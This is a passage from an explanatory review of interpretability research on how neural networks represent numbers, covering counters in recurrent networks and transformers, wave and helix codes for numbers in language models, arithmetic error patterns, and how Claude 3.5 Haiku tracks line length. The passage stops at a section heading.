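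The sum and the difference are axes at 45 degrees to the original ones. Distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such axes in larger networks:

1. The researchers choose a program and one of its variables, such as the single counter.
2. They run the network on two sequences and stop each at a random point. This gives a source vector, which supplies the new value, and a target vector, which receives it.
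3. They rotate both vectors, which describes them along new axes at right angles to one another.
4. They replace some entries of the rotated target, which they suppose hold the count, with the same entries of the rotated source.
5. They rotate the result back and let the target run continue from there.
6. They check whether the rest of the output is what the program predicts for the new value.

If Q is the rotation and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen entries and sets the others to zero, the new vector is

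h_new = Q⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source ]

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The method learns it from 10,000 example swaps, by adjusting Q to make the predicted outputs more likely while the network's own weights stay fixed. The score is the percentage of new swaps after which every remaining response and the end marker are correct. The researchers still have to choose how many entries to swap. Grant, Goodman and McClelland usually tried 16 and half of the vector, and kept the better result. (A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too.)

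### A single counter in recurrent networks

The next table gives the percentage of successful swaps for each counter.

| Network | Task | Single counter | Demonstration count | Response count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | multi-object | 94.6 | 48.1 | 41.7 |
| GRU | single-object | 90.8 | 60.6 | 47.7 |
| GRU | same-object | 37.0 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| LSTM | multi-object | 99.3 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| LSTM | single-object | 98.9 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
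| LSTM | same-object | 95.8 | 86.0 | 80.1 |

The single-counter program fits best in every case except the same-object GRUs, which fit neither program. The two-counter program gets middling scores because the single counter and the demonstration count are the same number before the trigger, so many swaps have the same predicted result under both programs. These scores do not mean that the networks use two counters half the time.

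The overall movement of the state also suggests a single counter. In a multi-object GRU, the state moves along a line as demonstrations arrive, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line as the network responds.

The researchers also tried swapping individual units in an LSTM with only 20 of them. The activations of two units closely tracked the count, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Most of the information that controlled the behaviour was outside these two units. In a network of this size, swapping one learned direction that runs across all the units, found with a more flexible map than a rotation, succeeded 82.6% of the time.

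Swapping the single counter began to work at about the same point in training as the networks learned the task. If a network had first memorised a separate response for each quantity and only later merged them into one counter, it would have solved the task well before the swaps worked. Grant, Goodman and McClelland take this as a sign that the networks tend towards simple, shared solutions from early in training. The single counter also fitted larger networks better, perhaps because they have more dimensions in which to keep the count and the phase at right angles.

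### Why the counter is graded

Grant, Goodman and McClelland call the counter "symbol-like" because they can replace its value and the network usually continues as the program predicts. They also call it "graded" because the failures depend on the values, whereas swaps would work equally well for any two numbers if the counter were a true symbol. In a multi-object GRU, swaps failed more often when the counts were large and when the old and new counts were far apart, and the success rate changed fairly smoothly with both.

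They compare this with the size and distance effects in people, who find numbers harder to compare when they are larger or closer together. The network's size effect is similar, but its distance effect is reversed, with more trouble for numbers that are further apart. The tasks also differ, since a swap involves no comparison. The failures may occur because the swap misses part of the count. The part left behind would then conflict with the new value, and the conflict would be greater between 4 and 15 than between 4 and 5.

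The size effect could arise because the networks get more practice with small numbers. A network has to pass through every smaller number to reach a larger one, so all 16 training quantities take the counter through 1, but only one takes it to 20. The swaps used to learn the rotation also contained more small numbers, so some of the errors may come from the measurement method. The researchers mention both possibilities but did not test them.

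The networks' behaviour was exact even though their activity was graded. Without intervention, they matched 17 tokens with 17, whereas a person relying on the approximate number system would often have produced 16 or 18. The 20-unit LSTM can do this because its state moves along the count direction in nearly equal steps, which are large enough for the network to tell neighbouring numbers apart. However, the state takes an extra step at the trigger and compensates by moving back two at the first response, and the phase direction also carries some of the count.

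Counting may encourage this linear arrangement because each step in counting moves between neighbouring numbers. McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters, a task in which alphabetical order doesn't matter. That task therefore doesn't obviously favour placing the letters along a line.

### Two programs that fit the same network

The same-object GRUs performed the task as well as the others, but swaps based on a rotation mostly failed. In one of these networks, the state again moves along a line during the demonstrations. At the trigger it jumps to the start of a parallel line, then moves in the same direction as before. This second movement resembles a progress bar that fills in five large steps after five demonstrations, or ten smaller steps after ten. The identical tokens may encourage this solution, because the simplest way for a network to respond to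 the same input is with the same kind of movement. The researchers wrote the progress bar as a fourth program, but with a rotation it succeeded in only 58.1% of swaps.

They then replaced the rotation with a more flexible linear map, whose axes need not be at right angles. With this map, swaps in the same-object GRUs succeeded 99.1% of the time for the single counter, 97.4% for the demonstration count and 98.1% for the response count, the last two of which belong to a different program.

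Both programs can fit because their variables are related. If a network holds the demonstration count d and the response count r, a linear map can calculate the single counter as d − r. But after the trigger, the single counter is not enough to recover d and r, since a value of 2 could mean 3 − 1 or 5 − 3. The two-counter swaps succeeded, which suggests that the networks keep some information about the original quantity that the single-counter program would discard. This seems to be true even of the multi-object GRUs, where the flexible map scored 91.7% for the demonstration count.

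The flexible map did not make every program fit. The progress bar reached 89.4% in the same-object GRUs and 72.2% in the multi-object ones. But the map succeeded with two programs, which does not show which of them, if either, the network runs. Grant, Goodman and McClelland claim only that someone can recover a counter and a phase from the state of the same-object GRUs and use them to control the network, not that the network has a separate counter and phase. The map must be restricted because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

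A swap can also mislead if it creates a state the network would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small example circuit in which an intervention produces the expected answer by activating a unit that normally stays silent.

### Transformers that count afresh

At each position, a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from the earlier positions, rather than carrying a single state from one step to the next. To test whether two-layer transformers store a running count, the researchers replaced the whole activation vector after the first layer at one response position. They did not need a rotation, because a stored count would have to be somewhere in that vector for the second layer to use it later.

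Suppose the target run has received three demonstrations and given one response, so two responses remain, and its vector is replaced with one from a run with four remaining. If the vector stored the count, the network should now produce four more responses. In 96.4% of trials, the replacement did not change the responses of the transformers trained on the multi-object task, so they were evidently recomputing the answer from the earlier tokens.

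These transformers also receive position information, and in the standard task the trigger's position reveals the quantity. To remove this shortcut, the researchers trained other transformers on sequences that included blank tokens, which did not count toward the quantity. They then looked for the +1 or −1 that the fresh-sum program assigns to each token. Swapping these values succeeded 93.5% of the time in the transformers trained with blanks and 80.0% in those trained without. Swapping a single counter rarely worked in either group.

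In a one-layer transformer without information about position, the mathematics is simple enough to follow. Attention produces a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. Leaving out the start marker and the trigger, as the researchers did for this analysis, n demonstrations and m responses give

(n·a·v_D + m·b·v_R) / (n·a + m·b)

where v_D and v_R are the contributions of each kind of token, and a and b are their weights. The result depends only on the ratio of m to n, so the network can stop when it reaches the value for equal numbers. When the researchers added the contribution of an extra demonstration or response, the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

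The formula also implies that exact matching becomes harder as the number grows, because a difference of one leaves the two quantities closer in ratio. If the weights are equal, responses make up 40% of the average when one is missing from a group of three, but 48.7% when one is missing from a group of twenty. The network has to distinguish both from the 50% that an exact match gives.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland also prove that a transformer with few layers cannot keep a running count the way a recurrent network does. They assume that each new state requires the state before it. Before any attention, only the start position has its state. The first layer can use that state to produce the one at position 1, the second layer can use that to produce the one at position 2, and so on, so the transformer needs at least t layers to produce the state at position t. A trial with 20 demonstrations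 has 41 tokens after the start marker by the time the network should stop, far too many for two layers.

The proof covers only states that a network has to build one step at a time. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a long series of updates can sometimes collapse into a single function of all the inputs. Counting is an example, because adding one twenty times gives the same result as summing twenty ones at once. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) describes other shortcuts that need far fewer layers than steps. A shallow transformer could therefore add up the demonstrations and store the total. The evidence that these transformers don't do so comes from the swaps, not the proof. Larger models can behave differently. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that in some language models, information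 about the count builds up across the positions of the items before later layers read it.

### Number without number words

Grant, Goodman and McClelland conclude that a neural system can develop symbol-like numbers without number words or built-in counting principles. The evidence about words is good, because the recurrent networks matched quantities exactly, including the four absent from their training, even though no token named a quantity. A learning system can therefore acquire an exact count without the memorised list of number words that is central to Carey's account of children. This does not show whether children can do the same, and their training is very different from the networks'.

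Much of the networks' exactness came from their training. Every training sequence was correct, and the training penalised any prediction that would have made the response one token too long or too short. Children matching two sets of objects rarely get such consistent correction. The tokens also arrived one at a time, so the networks never had to pick out the items in a scene or avoid counting one twice.

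Nobody programmed the networks to add one, but a recurrent network applies the same update after every token, which makes it easy to learn a state that moves one step at a time. The transformers learned the same task equally well without storing a counter, so the stored counter depended on the design of the network as well as on the task.

The range is a more serious limitation. The quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 all lie between numbers that the networks had seen, so a state that changes smoothly from 1 to 20 would handle them without any rule that extends further. Tests that stop at 20 also cannot rule out the possibility, which Rips and his co-authors raised about children, that the series might start again after the last number learned. However, *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) describes a 1999 experiment in which eight of 50 recurrent networks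 learned a very similar matching task and could handle sequences longer than those in their training.

A true symbol for five should also be useful for more than one purpose. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, trained some GRUs to match a quantity, others to give its remainder after division by four, and others to round it to the nearest multiple of three. Each kind had a number variable that he could swap within a network. He then tried to move these variables between networks, using a separate rotation for each network to allow for differences in their axes, but variables from different tasks were not fully interchangeable. This is understandable for remainders, because a network can do that task without distinguishing 5 from 9, which both leave a remainder of 1.

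## How language models represent the value of a written number

The matching networks had to build up each quantity one token at a time, whereas a language model that reads "47" receives the whole number at once, as a symbol. During training, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "47" and "48" start out as separate entries, just as "cat" and "Tuesday" do. Other models, such as Mistral and Qwen, split "47" into "4" and "7". Neither arrangement encodes that 48 is one more than 47, so the model has to learn this from text. Researchers have proposed four ways it might represent what it learns.

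| Form | How it would hold 47 | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 47 equal steps along one direction | 46 or 48 |
| Logarithmic scale | at 1.67, on a scale with 10 at 1 and 100 at 2 | a near miss, wider for larger numbers |
| Waves | an angle on each of several circles, plus a rough size | 37 or 57 |
| Separate digits | a 4 and a 7 | 41 or 87 |

The early evidence was contradictory. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), Zhu, Dai and Sui used linear probes and concluded that models encode a number's value linearly, while AlQuabeh and colleagues found logarithmic spacing along the main directions of variation. The disagreement may be partly about terminology. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes Zhu's probes as estimating the *logarithm*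 of the number. If so, "linearly" refers to the relationship between the activations and the number's logarithm, which is a compressed scale.

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) proposed that models represent each digit on its own circle with ten positions. They could recover digits from a model's activations with high accuracy. A pure digit code does not represent size separately, and 39 and 40 differ in both digits although they are neighbours. If models store numbers this way, an apparent scale of magnitude could be a by-product of the digits.

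### Adding with angles

The wave proposal also uses circles, but each circle represents the whole number. On a circle with ten positions 36° apart, 7 is at 7 × 36° = 252° and 8 is at 288°. The two angles add up to 540°. A full turn of 360° represents ten and returns to the starting point, so the sum ends up at 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. As the number represented by the angle increases, both rise and fall in waves that repeat every ten, so researchers call them waves, sinusoids or Fourier features with a period of 10. Other periods give other remainders. With a period of 2, even numbers are at 0° and odd numbers at 180°, so the angles for 7 and 8 add to 180°, the position of odd numbers. With a period of 5, 7 is at 144° and 8 is at 216°, and these add to 360°, the position of multiples of five.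 An odd multiple of five must end in 5, so these two waves together identify the same last digit as the wave with period 10.

None of these waves can distinguish 15 from 5, 25 or 1,005, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size. If the estimate places the answer between 11 and 19, only 15 fits, so it can be off by four in either direction. A single wave with a period of 1,000 could in principle distinguish every number below 1,000, but neighbouring numbers would be only 0.36° apart, and a little noise would mix them up. Combining a rough estimate with short waves avoids the need for such precision.

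Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new ones right. They then measured how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", one layer raised the scores of all even numbers and another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, while most layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108. The sum of just five waves gave 108 the highest score. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within ten of the right one.

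The rough size came mainly from the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and the remainders came mainly from attention. Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the layers' outputs and found that correct addition depended on both long and short waves. The same network, trained from scratch on sums, used only the long waves and was less accurate. With number embeddings from a pretrained model, it reached perfect accuracy on new sums. Models therefore seem to learn the short waves from ordinary text and can then use them for arithmetic.

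### The helix

A point that moves round a circle while also moving forwards traces out a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models store numbers in this way, with four circles and one shared line. They represent a number *a* by the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

which has nine entries, and use a fitted matrix to convert the list into an activation vector. They tested this on three models with sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

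To test whether the models used the helix, the researchers ran a sum such as 23 + 45 and replaced the activations for 23 with the fitted helix for another number, such as 31. If the helix captured what the models used, the score for the new answer, 76, should rise. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, copying the full original activations for the new number raised the new answer's score by 8.3, and the nine-entry helix raised it by 7.2. The nine main directions of variation raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by only 3.1. The circles without the line raised it by 6.8, so the line added little, probably because the circle with period 100 already gives a number's rough size.

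The helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit, but not when they shuffled the numbers before fitting it. Deleting the helix from the activations for a number harmed GPT-J's addition about as much as deleting those activations entirely. This is much better evidence that the model uses the helix than a close fit alone. However, for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the nine main directions of variation did better than the helix, so GPT-J seems to represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

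In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition, attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. How the middle layers combine the helices is still unknown. The layers could use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that computation in the model. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which was the best of the three models at addition.

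A straight line would make addition simpler, since a model could add two lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that explained 99.7% of the variation in its position. Adding along this line gave the right result less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles protect against small inaccuracies, much as written digits are more reliable than the marks on a slide rule.

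The helix overlaps with Levy and Geva's digit code, because a circle with period 10 is a circle for the last digit. The two proposals differ over the tens. In a digit code, 41 and 49 share the same position on the tens circle, whereas on a circle with period 100, 49 is further round than 41. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to GPT-J's numbers without those ending in 3, then checked where the missing numbers lay. They fell roughly in sequence, with 93 between 89 and 95, for example. At least in GPT-J, then, the position changes gradually within each ten. (In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a running count of characters follows a curve too.)

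### Reading exact values from embeddings

Earlier probes could estimate a number but rarely recover it exactly, which made it seem that models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the problem was in the probes. They studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999. A classifier normally needs several examples of each class, but each number has only one embedding in a model. They therefore built each probe around an assumed relationship between numbers, such as a line, an exponential curve, binary digits or waves, and tested the probe on numbers left out of its training.

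The wave probe identified almost every number in most of the models and did better than the other three. It got none right when they shuffled the embeddings, so it was not simply flexible enough to fit anything. The test was harsh on the line probe, which had to land within half a unit of the right number. A low score there does not rule out a line that gives the approximate size. (Nor does a high score settle which form the model itself uses.)

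Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this work to activations in later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Wave probes were more than 80% accurate in all but two of the reported cases, and more than 90% accurate in most. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on others, except the first and the last. The researchers call waves the "decisively dominant" scheme for numbers in language models.

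The results for OLMo 2 32B are hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models represent numbers in the same way. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, and the wave probe did badly on it, yet it got only 0.05% of sums wrong. A model can therefore add accurately without the usual wave pattern in its input embeddings.

Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the pattern affects arithmetic. In the smallest Llama 3 model, their probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. They adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers until the probe read them correctly, without changing the rest of the model. The error rate for additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and for multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment was small, and most of the errors remained, so imprecise embeddings can have caused only some of them.

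### A logarithmic scale

Cacioli, by contrast, found that the distances between numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fit a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in all the later layers he examined. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. He gave the models 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity". For each pair of numbers, he compared the distance between their activation vectors with the difference between their logarithms. The logarithms explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances, compared with 8% to 15% for digit counts.

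This comparison does not refute the digit code, because "digit count" means only how many digits a number has, which is three for both 200 and 700. Levy and Geva's proposal concerns the identity of each digit, which the comparison leaves out.

The choice of numbers also made waves with short periods almost impossible to detect. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 are multiples of ten. All multiples of ten sit at the same angle on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so these circles cannot contribute to the distances between them. Cacioli planned to search separately for periodic patterns only if the smooth curves fitted badly. They fitted well, so he did not run the search. His finding that no periodic account was needed is therefore weak evidence against waves.

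Even with a better choice of numbers, the overall distance between two representations would mostly reflect the largest components. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves with longer periods generally had greater amplitudes in GPT-J, so a long wave could account for most of the distance between two numbers while a smaller one determined the last digit. They also found that the distance between GPT-J's representations of two numbers grew more slowly as the numerical gap widened, which fits a compressed scale. The wave studies used probes to test whether exact values were recoverable. Their results did not rule out a compressed scale, because a model can represent exact values and a compressed magnitude at once.

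A model could thus combine a compressed representation of size with short waves that identify the exact number. Much of the conflict between the linear and logarithmic findings also disappears over short ranges, because a small part of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. The studies examined different layers, from input embeddings to the second half of the network, and used different prompts, from bare sums to full sentences. Prompts explain less of the disagreement, however, since Štefánik and colleagues also found waves for numbers in ordinary sentences.

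Interventions support the logarithmic scale less strongly than the helix. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and pushed their activations along the direction that best predicted the logarithm. In layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushing in a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had little more effect than a random push. He acknowledges that later layers might use magnitude in a way that pushing along one direction cannot reveal. The direction was also uncertain, since he fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers.

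The logarithmic pattern did not reliably produce human-like behaviour. Llama showed a ratio effect, with accuracy rising from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral had the same pattern, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. When asked to compare written numerals, it favoured one answer position and scored 50%.

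### Why different models learn similar codes

Short waves appear in so many models that they probably don't come from a particular design. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and much older methods for representing words. The same peaks appear even in a table of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

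Fu and colleagues prove with a simple construction that a peak does not mean a model can use the information. Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to 5 on a line at 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The odd numbers, at 1, 4 and 7, lie on average one unit beyond the even ones, at 0, 3 and 6. This regular difference produces a peak at period 2. But the two groups alternate along the line, so no single cut-off can separate odd from even. A linear probe needs the difference between groups to be large compared with the spread within each.

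They then trained several networks on the same ten billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could recover the last digit of each number. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and a newer type of recurrent network scored 78. An LSTM, the older recurrent design, scored about 0, even though its peak was larger than the transformer's. Adding shortcuts that carry each layer's input past the layer improved the LSTM's result.

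The next table shows how the transformer's score changed when Fu and colleagues altered its training text. The peaks survived every change.

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into sequences of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into sequences of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | 28.8 |
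| Numbers drawn at random with their usual frequencies | about 0 |

Models therefore learn usable remainders from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, also mattered. With a different one, the transformer's score on the original text fell to 72.1. Convergence on similar frequencies is therefore weaker evidence of a shared code than it may seem. Štefánik and colleagues found that eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers, but how often numbers appear in text could explain some of that agreement. It is harder to explain the accuracy of their probes this way, because the probes could recover individual values.

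According to Fu and colleagues, Karkada and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical explanation for the looping arrangement of months, years and places in language models, which they trace to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are, so January appears with February about as often as May appears with June. If this rule held exactly, each row in a table of how often the months appeared together would be the previous row shifted by one place. The basic components of any such table are sine and cosine waves, and a matching sine and cosine place the months on a circle. Whole numbers fit this explanation less well, because small ones are far more common than large ones.

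Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same code. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into blocks of three. The networks learned to separate numbers almost perfectly by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. They did not learn this separation when every number fitted into one token, and what they learned varied with the optimizer and the random starting point. The likely reason is that splitting a number forces the network to do clock-like addition, in which each block wraps around at 1,000. To add 700 and 800 within a block, it has to write 500 and carry one.

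The periods a model learns also depend on the base in which the numbers are written. Training on sums in base 15 gave usable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 therefore reflect the way people write numbers, not a general feature of quantity.

### What wrong answers reveal

GPT-J's wrong answers in addition are usually off by exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too low and 28% were exactly ten too high. These errors do not look much like the near misses of a rough magnitude or slips with written digits. Forgetting to carry would make an answer ten too low, but the errors were not significantly more common when the sum required a carry. The model's scores for possible answers rose and fell with a period of ten, so the highest-scoring wrong answers were ten away from the right one. We would expect this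 pattern if the model gets the short waves right and the rough size wrong.

In longer sums, the carry can behave like a graded quantity. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a four-billion-parameter Qwen model as it added three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, illustrates their idea. The tens and units add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 with some noise and then rounds down. The noise is unlikely to change the carry when the true value is 1.51, but it could push a value of 1.98 above 2 and make the hundreds digit one too high.

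As this predicts, errors clustered where the true value was near a whole number, and they tended to be off by one. Final-layer activations also changed gradually with this value, even among sums with the same carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that mistakes at close carries in some models fit a simpler description, in which each such column has the same independent chance of error. Both accounts combine a digit rule with an unreliable decision about the carry, but in Wen's that decision depends on a graded quantity.

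In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models. Unlike the errors in addition, the errors in multiplication did not cluster at close carries, and Wen's model fitted the results worse than a flat line. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average, which suggests that the model estimated the product's size well.

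However, a wrong answer to a multiplication can be close to the right one because the error is in a low-order digit. The product of 47 and 36 is 1,692, and getting the tens digit wrong by two changes it by only 1.2%. When multiplying numbers of one or two digits, Qwen3.5-2B gave about 3,000 wrong answers, and the tens digit was wrong in 2,920 of them. The small average error is therefore weak evidence that the model had estimated the size of the whole product.

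In Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. For 47 × 36, which is 1,692, the model would be much more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682. A carry that was one too small would give 1,682, so off-by-one carries cannot explain most of these mistakes. A misread magnitude cannot explain them either, because it would not make the model skip the nearest digit.

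Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model preserves a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This fits a wave with period 2, but the wave would have to represent the *tens digit*, because a period-2 wave for the whole product would only show the parity of its last digit. The result therefore points to a combination of the wave and digit proposals, in which the model works on one digit at a time and holds each digit as a set of remainders. The model may work this way partly because it also outputs numbers one digit at a time.

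The pattern does not hold in every model or every column. Wrong tens digits matched the correct ones in being odd or even 69.5% of the time in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in an older Qwen model trained for mathematics, but only at about the chance rate in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Gemma splits numbers into digits, as the Qwen models do, so tokenization alone cannot explain the difference. However, Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30% of the products right and may have been close to guessing on the harder ones. Even in Qwen3.5-2B, off-by-one errors replaced the pattern in the highest columns, making up 64% of mistakes in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands.

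Bolton and colleagues examined only the model's answers and did not intervene on its activations. They propose testing whether a probe can still tell odd from even in layers where the exact digit has become unclear, and whether changing the part of the activations it reads changes the digit the model writes.

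## How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text

A language model sometimes needs a quantity that appears nowhere in its input, such as the number of characters already in the current line. Source code, old emails and court rulings often keep their lines below a fixed width, so a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. (Anthropic first published the study online in October 2025.)

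A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of integers, one for each token. The integer for "also" does not encode the fact that the word has four letters.

### Room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

One test passage describes engineers choosing a metal. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, including the space before it. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word should be "tin", and the line would reach only 46.

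The passage doesn't state its limit of 50 characters per line. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. After "also called", the model should therefore continue with "tin" in one version and will probably need to start a new line in the "aluminum" version, where it gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word. To study these quantities separately, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku had adapted to every width and predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

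### Ten features along one curve

A linear probe can predict the character count from the model's activations after the first two layers with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The probe needs only one direction in which the activations rise steadily with the count. They may vary in other directions too, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line.

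Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and the six directions in which they vary most account for 95% of the variation. The curve looks like a helix when plotted in the first three of these directions.

The researchers had first noticed the count through sparse features. In a dictionary of ten million, they found ten that respond to position in the line. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so usually two are active at once. On the word "called", for example, the features covering counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 were both active. Their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them, much as a few units tuned to different numerosities can indicate how many dots a picture contains. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives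 nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

The ranges are wider for higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with number perception in animals, which also becomes less precise as numbers grow. They did not test whether the model's mistakes show a ratio effect, so the comparison covers only its representation of number, not its behaviour.

### Why the curve ripples

A single dimension would be too small for 150 counts. If the counts were equally spaced along a line, either the steps would be tiny and noise would blur neighbouring counts, or the highest counts would need enormous activations. Those would not help much, because transformers rescale their vectors before each layer. After rescaling, mainly a vector's direction matters, and the directions of all points on a straight line fit within 180 degrees.

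At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own dimension. This would use up 150 dimensions needed for other information, and an error of one character would look the same as an error of a hundred. A curve uses only a few dimensions and keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones separate.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for right angles to −1 for opposite directions. Ideally, the vector for a count of 60 would be similar to those for 59 and 61 and at right angles to those for all distant counts. Because of the compromise, similarity in the model instead falls below zero as the counts move apart, then rises above zero again. Engineers call these ripples "ringing".

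The mathematics is simplest if the counts lie round a circle, so that there are no ends. A sharp peak in similarity is then a sum of many waves, from slow to fast. Each wave needs two dimensions, for its sine and cosine, and a constant needs one. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the two slowest waves. If the peak is very narrow, all the waves have about the same weight, and the similarity of two counts separated by an angle θ is

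(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 when θ is 0°, falls to 0 at 72°, reaches about −0.25 at 108° and rises to 0.20 at 180°. Higher-frequency waves would have cancelled these ripples, but the space has too few dimensions to include them.

Ringing also appeared in a simulation without a language model. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. Ripples arise whenever many ordered values have to share a few dimensions, so they are not evidence of anything specific to text or counting.

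### Estimating the count from tokens

The model builds the curve mostly with attention heads. These units run in parallel within a layer's attention mechanism, and each weights the earlier positions differently.

The heads that matter for counting use the last line break as a reference point. Near the start of a line, each of these heads puts all its weight on the line break. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it starts to spread its weight over the recent tokens instead. The weight left on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains. Tokens in English text average a little over four characters, so the weight also gives an estimate of the line's length in characters.

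One attention head in the first layer gives its full weight to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, adding activity for character counts of 5 to 20 and suppressing activity for 30 to 80. Once it gives the line break no weight, the line must have about eight tokens, so the head adds activity for a count of about 40. It then shifts this estimate down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

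Each head in the first layer moves the activations almost along a straight line, and a curve forms only when the heads' outputs are added together. The five most important heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer, for a total of eleven, raises this to 0.97.

This procedure resembles estimating the size of an audience by multiplying the number of rows by the usual number of seats per row, then adjusting for rows that look short. It does not pair characters with anything or go through them one at a time, as a set-theoretic count would.

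### Comparing two counts by rotation

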